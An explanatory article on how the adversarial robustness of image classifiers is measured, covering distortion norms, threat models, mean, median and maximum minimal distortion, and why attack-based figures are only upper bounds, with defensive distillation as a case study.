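# Measuring adversarial robustness by the distortion needed for full misclassification, and comparing defences across papers

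## Adversarial examples and the two questions a robustness figure can answer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known cases come from image recognition. A model labels a photograph correctly, an attacker adds a change too faint for a person to notice, and the model then labels it as something else. Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to such changes.

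Most of the research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and return one label from a fixed set. A neural-network classifier usually computes a score between 0 and 1 for each label, with the scores adding up to 1, and returns the label with the highest score (Carlini and Wagner, 2016, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested networks trained on handwritten digits and on photographs. For every image they tried, they found a nearly identical one that the network got wrong, and they called these images adversarial examples. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early instances of the phenomenon to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that simple spam filters had the same weakness.

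The attacker adds a perturbation r to the original input x, so the model receives x + r. An attack searches for a small r that makes the model misclassify the input. Random search works poorly because, according to Szegedy and colleagues, adversarial examples sit in low-probability "pockets" that random sampling seldom hits. Most attacks therefore use the model's gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which a small change raises the model's error. The simplest such attack, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. Stronger attacks take many smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each.

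A defence is any change to the model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to make this search fail. Adversarial training, for instance, generates adversarial examples during training and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. Other defences clean up the image before it reaches the classifier. NIST warns that researchers have repeatedly published defences after testing them on weak attacks, and that stronger attacks then broke these defences.

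### How large is a perturbation?

Calling a perturbation "small" requires a rule for measuring its size. Such a rule is a norm, and the size of a perturbation under a stated norm is its distortion. Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A perturbation that brightens the first pixel by 0.1, darkens the third by 0.2 and leaves the others alone is written (0.1, 0, −0.2, 0). Four norms are in common use.

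- ℓ0 is the number of values that changed, here 2.
- ℓ1 is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs: 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3.
- ℓ2 is the ordinary Euclidean length: √(0.1² + 0.2²) = √0.05 ≈ 0.224.
- ℓ∞ is the largest single change, here 0.2.

The middle two are cases of one formula,

$$\|r\|_p = \left(\sum_i |r_i|^p\right)^{1/p},$$

with p = 1 and p = 2. As p grows, the largest change dominates the sum and the result approaches ℓ∞. (ℓ0 is strictly a count and not a norm, but the field treats it as one.)

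On larger images, which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the norm. Suppose an image has 784 pixels. Shifting every pixel by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.1 and an ℓ2 distortion of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Changing a single pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1 under both norms. The first perturbation is therefore a tenth the size of the second under ℓ∞, but nearly three times its size under ℓ2.

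Image files usually store brightness as whole numbers from 0 to 255, but most papers rescale these values to the range 0 to 1. An ℓ∞ distortion of 8/255 therefore means that no value changed by more than 8 on the original scale. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once under ℓ0 if any of its values changed, whereas counting values separately could count the same pixel three times.

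None of the norms matches human perception well. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most pictures, is a large change under any of these norms.

### What the attacker wants, knows and may do

A robustness claim holds only against a particular kind of attacker, which the threat model describes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that a claim without one is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. If the claim is that a defence withstands ℓ2 perturbations up to 1.5, an attack that succeeds with an ℓ∞ perturbation below 0.1 is informative but does not refute it, because the claim does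 not cover ℓ∞ attacks.

The main distinction among attack goals is between untargeted attacks, which succeed with any wrong label, and targeted attacks, which succeed only with a label chosen in advance. If an image shows a cat, an untargeted attack succeeds when the model labels it as anything else, while a targeted attack might require the label "dog". Sometimes only one kind of error matters. Malware authors, for example, want a malicious program to be classified as harmless and gain nothing from the reverse.

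For the same model and image, an untargeted attack never needs a larger perturbation than a targeted one, provided both searches are perfect, because the nearest example with any wrong label is at least as close as the nearest example with one particular wrong label. The distance for a targeted attack also depends on which label is the target. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random wrong label, the easiest one and the hardest.

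An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box to black-box access. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be the full set of scores or only the final label. Even with this limited access, NIST notes, recent methods can fool a classifier, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Evaluations of defences usually assume white-box access. Carlini and colleagues justify this by Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. A defence may keep some values secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input, but it must not depend on keeping its design secret.

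Capabilities are the changes that the attacker may make. Research usually limits them with a budget, ε. The attacker receives a randomly drawn image and may add any perturbation whose distortion is at most ε under the chosen norm. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences use these rules, often without stating them. They also set out looser rules that fit real attackers better. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or re-film the picture as crudely as he likes, as long as viewers can still follow the fight. A spammer can write a new message instead of altering an existing one, and someone trying to unlock a stolen phone can show the camera anything.

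### The images and the unattacked score

Three image collections recur throughout this literature. MNIST, which LeCun, Cortes and Burges document in *The MNIST Database*, contains grey-level images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values. The first 5,000 test images are cleaner and easier than the last 5,000, so attacking only the first few hundred to save time can give misleading results.

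CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST. It contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 10,000 of them for testing, in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image has 3,072 values, three per pixel, so shifting every value by 0.1 produces an ℓ2 distortion of about 5.5, compared with 2.8 on MNIST.

ImageNet is far larger, with more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs in over 20,000 categories. Robustness research mostly uses the subset from an annual recognition contest, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. This subset has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories (*Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026).

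A model's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it labels correctly. It belongs beside every robustness figure because some defences lower it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes the model mislabels the image. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack succeed more often.

### Two questions and their formulas

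Given a norm and a threat model, we can ask how far an attacker must move an input before the model gets it wrong, or how badly the model does if the attacker may move every input by up to a fixed amount. Carlini and colleagues give a formula for each.

The answer to the first is the expected minimal distortion:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x':\, f(x')\neq y} D(x,x')\right].$$

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f(x′) the model's label for an altered input x′, and D(x, x′) the distance between the two inputs, usually under one of the four norms. The bracketed term is the minimal distortion of a single input, which is the distance to the nearest point that the model gets wrong. The symbol 𝔼 is the average over inputs, in practice over a set of test images, though many papers report the median instead. For a targeted attack with target label t, the condition under "min" becomes f(x′)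 = t.

If the model already gets x wrong, the minimal distortion is zero. Carlini and Wagner note that if a classifier is right 80% of the time, an attack that can pick the easiest wrong label needs no change in 20% of cases. Some papers don't count these cases, because they call an input adversarial only if the model labelled the original correctly.

The second question has as its answer the expected worst-case loss within the budget:

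$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\, D(x,x')\leq\varepsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\right].$$

L is a loss, a number that increases as the model's output gets worse. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. With that choice, the formula gives the share of inputs that have a misclassified point within distance ε, and robust accuracy is 1 minus that share. Attack programs generally maximise a smoother loss because this 0-or-1 loss has no useful gradient. The evaluator counts the wrong labels after the attack.

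Suppose four test images have minimal distortions of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.33 under ℓ∞. The mean is 0.10 and the median is 0.035. With a budget of 0.03, the attacker succeeds on the first two images, so robust accuracy is 50%. With a budget of 0.1, only the last image is still classified correctly, so robust accuracy is 25%. Clean accuracy, which is robust accuracy at a budget of zero, is 75%. The mean and median answer the first question by giving a typical distance, while robust accuracy answers the second by giving the share of distances that exceed a chosen budget. Szegedy and colleagues answered the first question in 2013 by reporting the average distortion at which a network's accuracy fell to zero. Both answers can be read from the robustness curve, which plots robust accuracy against every budget.

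Both formulas are defined by a true minimum or maximum over all permitted inputs, which nobody can compute exactly for most networks. Published figures are therefore nearly always calculated from the best perturbations an attack found.

### Who needs the answer

Carlini and colleagues list three common reasons for measuring robustness, and each reason shapes what a useful measurement looks like.

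For a security engineer who expects an attack, the minimal distortion is a rough stand-in for how conspicuous the attacker has to be, and the worst-case loss measures how often an attacker with given means will get through. Real attacks on classifiers happen. NIST cites more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool the face-recognition service ID.me with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people, in order to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. It also cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing optimal perturbations.

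Cases like these are why the security motive for small perturbations is in dispute. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to keep their changes indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling one. In their best-known counterexample, a vandal who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Carlini and colleagues concede that ℓp budgets match real threats poorly and that robustness to small perturbations does not imply robustness to realistic attacks. They still defend these budgets because a model that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks too. This narrower defence seems right, and it makes a bad robustness score more informative to an engineer than a good one.

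Someone testing worst-case behaviour may be worried about rare failures that ordinary testing will miss, rather than about a human enemy. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault. An attack searches for such failures deliberately. If a strong attacker searches every permitted change and finds nothing, that is good evidence that chance will not produce a failure within the same limits. For this purpose, the budget should cover the variation that will occur in use, whether or not a person could see it.

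The last reason is to track progress in machine learning. On many image tasks, models and people have similar accuracy on clean images, but perturbations can reduce a model that outscores humans to the level of random guessing. Robustness therefore measures something that clean accuracy does not. Small budgets also have a practical advantage, which Gilmer and colleagues trace to early work on the subject. If a change is too small to alter what a picture shows, the original label still applies, so researchers can test a model on endless new inputs without paying anyone to label them. The early researchers meant this as a toy problem whose solution would carry over to harder ones. Gilmer and colleagues judged that by 2018 the best solutions mostly optimised the measure directly and did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack.

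## The distortion at which every input is misclassified

Szegedy and colleagues obtained their average distortion by running a separate search for every image. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the perturbation r that solves

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+r)=l,\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The first condition requires the network to return the label l. The second keeps all m pixel values between black and white, so the result is still a valid image. Because l is fixed in advance, this is a targeted attack.

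The problem is hard to solve in this form. The network's label stays constant over large regions and then jumps, which gives a gradient-based search nothing to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition on the label with a penalty:

$$\min_r\; c\,|r| + \mathrm{loss}_f(x+r,\,l)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x+r\in[0,1]^m.$$

The loss is small when the network gives the label l a high score, so the search now balances a small perturbation against a high score for l, and c sets how much the perturbation's size counts. For each c, they minimised the sum with a version of L-BFGS that keeps pixel values within their limits. L-BFGS is a standard optimisation method that uses recent gradients to estimate how a function curves. They used a line search to try different values of c. Because c multiplies the size of r, the smallest perturbation comes from the largest c at which the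 network still returns l, although they describe the goal as finding the minimum such c. The procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), but a neural network's loss is not, so the result is an approximation.

### The figures from 2013

The size of each perturbation was its root mean square change per pixel,

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (x'_i-x_i)^2}{n}},$$

where x′ is the altered image and n is the number of pixels, 784 for MNIST. This is the ℓ2 distortion divided by √n. Multiplying by √784 = 28 recovers the ℓ2 distortion, so a figure of 0.062 corresponds to about 1.74.

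Szegedy and colleagues averaged this quantity over the MNIST training images for six models. Three were linear classifiers that differed only in λ, the strength of weight decay, which penalises large weights during training. Two were networks with two hidden layers. The sixth was a linear classifier on top of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. The ℓ2 column is converted from their averages.

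| Model | Test error | Average distortion | In ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 | 1.74 |
| Linear, λ = 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 | 2.80 |
| Linear, λ = 1 | 20% | 0.14 | 3.92 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 | 1.62 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 | 1.82 |
| Autoencoder with classifier | 1.9% | 0.086 | 2.41 |

At these distortions, each model misclassified all of its own altered images, but other models often did not. The images altered to fool the 100-unit network fooled the 200-unit network only 6.6% of the time. Images made for the linear model with λ = 1 fooled the other five models between 34% and 76% of the time, but those perturbations were also the largest. Size clearly affects how often perturbations fool other models. In a separate experiment on test images, enlarging the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised the error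 of another network, trained on the same data, from 26% to 98%.

Random noise does much less damage than an attack of the same size. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors in the 100-unit network. Noise of 0.3, about five times the distortion an attack needed, caused errors on 5% of the images.

Dividing the ℓ2 distortion by √n makes figures from images of different sizes look comparable, but it can change which is larger. For AlexNet, an ImageNet network, Szegedy and colleagues report an average of 0.0065 after this division over 64 images, about a tenth of the typical MNIST figure. If those images had AlexNet's usual 224 × 224 × 3 values, the ℓ2 distortion was about 2.5, which is larger than the distortion needed for four of the six MNIST models.

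### What "100% misclassification" can refer to

The last column of the original table gives, in the paper's words, the "minimum average pixel level distortion necessary to reach 0% accuracy". This phrase can describe three different numbers.

- The mean of the minimal distortions. Each input receives its own smallest perturbation, and the figure is the average size. This is what Szegedy and colleagues estimated.
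- The maximum of the minimal distortions. This is the smallest single budget that lets an attacker defeat every input, so the hardest input alone determines it.
- The mean distortion of an attack that happens to succeed on every input. Nothing guarantees that its perturbations are minimal, so the figure depends on the attack's settings as well as on the model.

*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014), an early defence paper, used the same penalty but saved time by fixing one value of c for each data set and model. Gu and Rigazio chose the c that gave the smallest total distortion while the network still misclassified more than 99% of the attacked images. A c low enough for the difficult images is lower than the easy ones need, so the attack distorts the easy images more than necessary. The result is similar to the 2013 measure, but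 it is the mean distortion the attack produces at that c rather than the mean of the smallest distortions that cause misclassification.

Their defence, the deep contractive network, adds a training penalty that discourages each layer's output from changing much when its input changes slightly. It raised the average distortion from 0.084 to 0.107 for a network with two hidden layers of 100 units, and from 0.095 to 0.106 for a convolutional network. Error on clean inputs also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3% and from 0.9% to 1.2% respectively. The attack succeeded every time with or without the defence. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), calls the deep contractive network perhaps one of the earliest defences proposed after the 2013 discovery of adversarial examples, so defence research began by using distance to measure robustness.

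### Mean, median and maximum on the same inputs

Suppose that two models face the same six inputs under the same norm, and that we know every minimal distortion exactly.

| Model | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Input 5 | Input 6 | Mean | Median | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 3.8 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.1 |

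Model A is more robust by the mean and the maximum, while model B is more robust by the median. On each of inputs 2 to 5, fooling B takes 0.3 more distortion than fooling A. A's lead comes entirely from input 6, and without that input A's mean falls to 0.44 and B's to 0.68. Most people choosing which of the two to deploy would probably pick B, unless input 6 mattered far more than the rest.

An attack's mean distortion could be almost any value above these means. An attack that exceeds every minimum by half still succeeds on all six inputs, and its mean distortion against A would be 1.5. An attack that applies the same distortion to every input would need 3.8 to defeat A, so its mean would also be 3.8.

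Several papers prefer the median because a few extreme inputs cannot move it far. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) describes it as the perturbation size at which the model's accuracy is 50%, and points out that it does not require choosing a perturbation budget, which could bias the result. That paper counts failed attacks as infinite distances, so a single failure would make the mean infinite but barely affect the median. If an attack fails on more than half of the inputs, the median is infinite too, as *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) notes.

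The NeurIPS 2018 contest described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) also used the median. For each image, the organisers took the smallest perturbation that any of five attacks found, and a model's score was the median size of these perturbations. The winning team's paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), instead reports a mean ℓ2 distance 11.41% above the runner-up's. As models A and B show, a model can lead in the mean without leading in the median, so that percentage does not give the winning margin under the contest's rule.

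The mean also causes trouble in training. Yan, Guo and Zhang (2018), in *Deep Defense*, trained networks to increase their own minimal distortions. When they added up the distortions, a few extremely robust images dominated the total, and the vulnerable images improved too little. They switched to an exponential function that gives more weight to correctly classified images with unusually small distortions.

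Proved distances have the same weakness. Randomised smoothing is a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. It lets researchers calculate a certified radius, a distortion below which no adversarial example exists, and papers on the method often report the average of these radii. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) show in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* that this average is extremely sensitive to gains on easy inputs. In their experiments, training methods that raised the average consistently made models less robust on hard inputs. They then deliberately discarded hard inputs, optimised heavily for easy ones, and obtained the best average certified radius on CIFAR-10. This shows that a mean distance can increase without robustness improving where it is weakest.

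### Inputs that the model already gets wrong

Both models above misclassify input 1 before any attack, so its minimal distortion is zero. Leaving it out raises A's mean from 1.0 to 1.2 and B's from 0.75 to 0.9. The order does not change, because this removes one zero from each model's mean.

When models differ in clean accuracy, their ranking can depend on whether inputs misclassified before the attack are counted as zero or dropped. Suppose a model C classifies only three of the six inputs correctly, each with a minimal distortion of 1.4. Its mean is 0.7 with the zeros, the lowest of the three models, and 1.4 without them, the highest. Dropping misclassified inputs therefore favours a model that fails on difficult images before the attack begins, so counting them as zero seems the better convention.

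Another convention measures the distance from each input to the nearest point where the classifier's own label changes, regardless of the correct label. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) use it in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. An image that the model gets wrong has a positive distance under this convention, and the perturbation that changes its label may correct the error. Fawzi and colleagues note that their measure is therefore larger than the one from 2013. The choice of convention makes little difference on MNIST, where good models have about 1% error, but it can affect a third or more of the images on ImageNet.

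Clean accuracy also changes what a median describes. To compare defences, Yan and colleagues estimated the median with one attack, computing the smallest budget at which the fast gradient sign method makes their own defended network misclassify half of the images. Their defended AlexNet has a clean accuracy of 57.11% on ImageNet, so it gets 42.89% of the images wrong with no attack. The attack has to defeat only another 7.11%, which is about one in eight of the images that the network initially got right. The resulting budget therefore describes only the most fragile eighth of those images. Their MNIST network has a clean accuracy of 99.34%, so its median does describe a typical image. Any model with clean accuracy below 50% has a median of zero, however robust it is on the images it gets right.

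### Distortion relative to the image

A perturbation of a given length is a larger share of a dark image than of a bright one. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, divide each distortion by the length of the image itself and average the result:

$$\hat\rho_{\text{adv}}(f)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\frac{\|\hat r(x)\|_2}{\|x\|_2}.$$

Here 𝒟 is the test set, |𝒟| is the number of images in it, and r̂(x) is the perturbation that their attack, DeepFool, finds for x. DeepFool builds on the linear case, where the minimal distortion has a simple exact formula. If a linear two-class classifier chooses its label by the sign of w·x + b, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₂. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the boundary that this approximation predicts, and repeats until the label changes. Like Fawzi and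 colleagues, it measures the distortion needed to change the predicted label.

On this scale, LeNet, a small convolutional network, scored 0.20 on MNIST, so the perturbation was on average a fifth as long as the image. Two CIFAR-10 networks scored 0.023 and 0.030, and two ImageNet networks 0.0027 and 0.0019. These numbers are easier to picture than raw ℓ2 distances, but they depend on the length of the image as well as on the classifier. If two images have lengths of 5 and 10 and each needs a perturbation of length 1, their relative distortions are 0.2 and 0.1, although the decision boundary is equally far from both.

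The relative and plain versions can rank real networks differently. The supplement to *Deep Defense* gives both for two undefended ImageNet networks under the DeepFool attack. AlexNet has a relative distortion of 0.00298 and a plain ℓ2 distortion of 0.29, while ResNet has 0.00163 and 0.69. AlexNet looks almost twice as robust by the relative figure, and ResNet more than twice as robust by the plain one. Dividing plain by relative gives a rough image length of 97 for AlexNet and 423 for ResNet, even though both classify the same kind of photographs. The two networks most likely receive their pixel values on different scales. Dividing by the image's length cancels a uniform change of scale, so the relative figure is probably more trustworthy here.

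Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also found that a weak attack may not reach 100% misclassification when they compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which applies the same budget ε to every image. On some data sets, the fast gradient sign method could not make the network misclassify every image even when ε was very large, because it takes one step in one direction and may end up somewhere the network still labels correctly. So they used the smallest ε at which the network misclassified 90% of the images. The figures for the fast gradient sign method therefore come from a single budget nearly large enough for the hardest images, while DeepFool's come from a separate search for each image.

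The two measurements ranked CaffeNet and GoogLeNet differently. With DeepFool, CaffeNet scored 0.0027 and GoogLeNet 0.0019, so CaffeNet appeared more robust. With the fast gradient sign method, CaffeNet scored 0.035 and GoogLeNet 0.047, so GoogLeNet appeared more robust, and both scores were more than ten times larger. Both the attack and the statistic changed, so it isn't clear which of them caused the reversal.

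### How often and how badly

A single average hides whether a model fails slightly on many inputs or severely on a few. Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, separate the two. They write ρ(f, x) for the ℓ∞ distance from an input x to the nearest point with a different label, and set a threshold ε beyond which they no longer care. The adversarial frequency is the share of inputs with an adversarial example within the threshold:

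$$\phi(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr_x\left[\rho(f,x)\leq\varepsilon\right].$$

The adversarial severity is the average distance among those inputs only:

$$\mu(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\rho(f,x)\mid\rho(f,x)\leq\varepsilon\right].$$

The name is awkward, because a smaller number means a more severe problem. Their threshold was 20 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Bastani and colleagues tested a version of LeNet on MNIST, then trained it further on adversarial examples generated by their own search method. After two rounds, the frequency improved from 7.15% to 5.03%, but the average distance among the vulnerable inputs fell from 12.4 to 11.7, which is worse by their definition.

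These results need not conflict, since the severity averages over a different set of inputs each time. Suppose three inputs have distances of 5, 15 and 19, with a threshold of 20. The severity is 13. If a defence moves the last input from 19 to 25 and leaves the others unchanged, that input no longer counts and the severity falls to 10. The figure looks worse although no input has become easier to attack. It therefore makes sense to treat frequency as the main statistic, as Bastani and colleagues do, and to use severity only to separate models with similar frequencies. For example, further training of their CIFAR-10 network barely changed the frequency, from 61.5% to 59.6%, but the average distance rose from 2.82 to 3.88, so the vulnerable images had become somewhat harder to attack.

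Estimating severity also requires an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation. Bastani and colleagues point out that the fast gradient sign method cannot estimate severity, because every adversarial example it produces has the same ℓ∞ distortion, ε.

### Useless classifiers and impossible distances

A large distortion does not imply a good classifier. The extreme case, which Fawzi and colleagues mention, is a constant classifier that returns the same label for every input, so no perturbation can change the label. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it misclassifies 90% of the images without any perturbation, so their minimal distortion is zero. It always classifies the other 10% correctly, so their minimal distortion is infinite. The mean and maximum are therefore infinite, and the median is zero. If we instead measure the distortion needed to change the predicted label,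 even the median is infinite. Sun and colleagues similarly prove that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average certified radius.

A milder version of the constant classifier's problem was already present in 2013. Ranking the six models by average distortion alone would put the least accurate one first. That model, the linear classifier with λ = 1, had an average distortion of 0.14 and a test error of 20%, by far the highest of the six. Szegedy and colleagues had trained it with extreme weight decay to see whether adversarial examples would still exist. Among the three linear models, error rose with distortion.

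Fawzi and colleagues suggest comparing distortions only between classifiers with similar error rates. On that basis, only the three models in the 2013 table with test errors between 1.5% and 1.9% can be compared. Of these, the autoencoder model needed the largest perturbations, 0.086 compared with 0.058 and 0.065 for the other two.

Some reported distances are impossible for any classifier. Carlini and colleagues give two limits that a reader can check without running anything. Pixel values between 0 and 1 are all within 0.5 of mid-grey, so an attacker allowed an ℓ∞ distortion of 0.5 can turn any image into the same solid grey image. The classifier has to give that image one label, which is wrong for nine-tenths of the images in a balanced ten-class test set. At least 90% of the minimal distortions are therefore 0.5 or less, and a reported median of 0.6 means that the attack failed to find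 them.

The other limit applies to ℓ2 distances on MNIST. An attacker can replace a digit with the most similar image of a different digit, and a classifier that labels the new image correctly will change its answer. The median ℓ2 distance between such pairs is below 9, so a median minimal distortion above 9 is not feasible. In the units used in 2013, this is about 0.32, well above every value in the table.

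Gu and Rigazio print their distortion formula as the mean of the squared changes, without a square root. The same check shows that this is almost certainly a misprint. Taken literally, their 0.107 for the defended 100-unit network would correspond to an ℓ2 distortion of √(0.107 × 784) ≈ 9.2, which is more than the typical distance to a different digit. With the square root, it corresponds to 0.107 × 28 ≈ 3.0, in line with the results from 2013.

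A reported distance can pass these checks and still be far too large, because an attack may miss the nearest adversarial example.

### The case for measuring distance

Evaluators report a distance for unbounded attacks because the success rate doesn't show how robust an ordinary classifier is. With no limit on distortion, the attacker can always replace the image with one from another class, so the attack should succeed every time. If it doesn't, Carlini and colleagues conclude that someone has applied the attack incorrectly. Under an unbounded attack, models differ only in how much distortion is needed to fool them, so Carlini and colleagues recommend the mean or median distance as the most useful single number. To get a meaningful success rate, an evaluator has to count every perturbation above a stated size as a failure.

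Fawzi and colleagues give an example of two classifiers that are equally accurate but differ in how much distortion is needed to fool them. Their images contain a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a tiny amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. A linear classifier that adds up the pixels gets every image right, but only by detecting the difference in brightness. For an image with d pixels, an ℓ2 distortion of √d × a is enough to fool it. With 25 pixels and a = 0.01, that is 0.05, an invisible change. For images of four pixels, they show that a quadratic classifier can recognise the direction of the line. It also gets every image right, but an attacker has to change the line visibly to fool it. An unbounded attack defeats both classifiers every time, so their accuracy under that attack is also the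 same.

Gu and Rigazio found something similar in a defence they tried before the contractive network. They trained an autoencoder to remove adversarial perturbations from MNIST images and placed it in front of the classifier. This reduced the convolutional network's error on the altered images from 100% to 2.6%. They then attacked the autoencoder and classifier as one network. The average distortion needed to fool the combined network was 0.038, compared with 0.095 for the classifier alone. Adding the autoencoder had made the system easier to fool, and attack success rates near 100% in both cases would not have shown this.

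## Why a measured distortion is only an upper bound

A successful attack on an image shows that a misclassified input exists at the distance the attack reached, but a closer one may exist. If an attack finds an adversarial example at an ℓ2 distance of 2, the image's minimal distortion is at most 2, but it could be 1.9 or 0.1. The measured distortion is therefore an upper bound on the minimal distortion. Since readers take a large distortion as a sign of robustness, a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is.

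A measured distortion can be far above the minimum. In *Towards adversarial robustness with 01 loss neural networks*, Xue, Xie and Roshan (2020) ran two attacks on the same CIFAR-10 image and the same network. Both attacks use only the model's final label. The Boundary Attack found an ℓ2 distortion of 2.72 and HopSkipJump found 0.82, even though they ran each attack ten times and kept the smallest result. With the Boundary Attack alone, the network would have looked more than three times as robust on this image. They also stopped both attacks after 100 iterations to save time, so even 0.82 may be well above the minimum.

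If the distortion measured for each image is an upper bound, so are the mean and the median, unless the evaluator drops the images on which the attack failed. Carlini and Wagner compared several versions of their attack on MNIST, each minimising a different function. With the hardest wrong label as the target, one version succeeded on only 18% of attempts, with a mean ℓ2 distortion of 2.93 over those successes. Another succeeded every time, with a mean of 6.03. The version that usually failed looks twice as strong by the mean alone, but its 2.93 covers only its successes, so it is not an upper bound on the mean for all attempts.

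### The cost of an exact answer

Most of the networks in this literature use ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive (the unit is on) and zero otherwise (the unit is off). If we fix which units are on, the network becomes a linear function, and finding the nearest misclassified point is a routine optimisation problem. But a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns, each with its own region of inputs, and the nearest adversarial example could lie in any of these regions.

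Xue and colleagues cite earlier proofs that computing the minimal distortion of a ReLU network, or even approximating it, is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in time polynomial in its size. This worst-case result doesn't rule out exact answers for particular small networks. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that checking one input on a network of a few hundred neurons could take a few hours. Image classifiers of practical size were then far too large for exact computation, so researchers usually measured distance with attacks.

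### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation shows how far an attack-based result can be from the truth. Papernot and colleagues proposed this defence, and Carlini and Wagner report that it had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, published by Brendel, Rauber and colleagues in 2019, listed the original claim for MNIST as a robust accuracy of 99.06% against an attacker who may change up to 112 of the 784 pixels.

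The defence alters the last step of the network. Before a classifier returns scores that add up to 1, it computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into the final scores:

$$\text{softmax}(z,T)_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature makes the scores more even. Defensive distillation trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and uses it to relabel the training images with its full set of scores, so a picture of a seven might get the label "80% seven, 20% one". It then trains a second network of the same shape on these soft labels, at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 before the network is used. Its designers hoped that soft labels would prevent overfitting and so remove the "blind spots" in which adversarial examples were thought to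 lie.

Training divides the second network's logits by the temperature, 100, and as a side effect the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner added up the absolute values of the logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. If the winning logit leads the next by 5, the runner-up's score at temperature 1 is e⁻⁵ times the winner's, or about 0.7%. If the lead is 500, the ratio is e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the score to zero. It usually rounds the gradient to zero too, which leaves an attack that follows the gradient with no direction to move in.

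Larger logits alone do not make a network more robust. If we multiply every logit by 100, the largest one remains the largest, so every input keeps its label and every minimal distortion stays the same. (A distilled network has also been through a second round of training, so its decision boundary does differ somewhat from the original's.)

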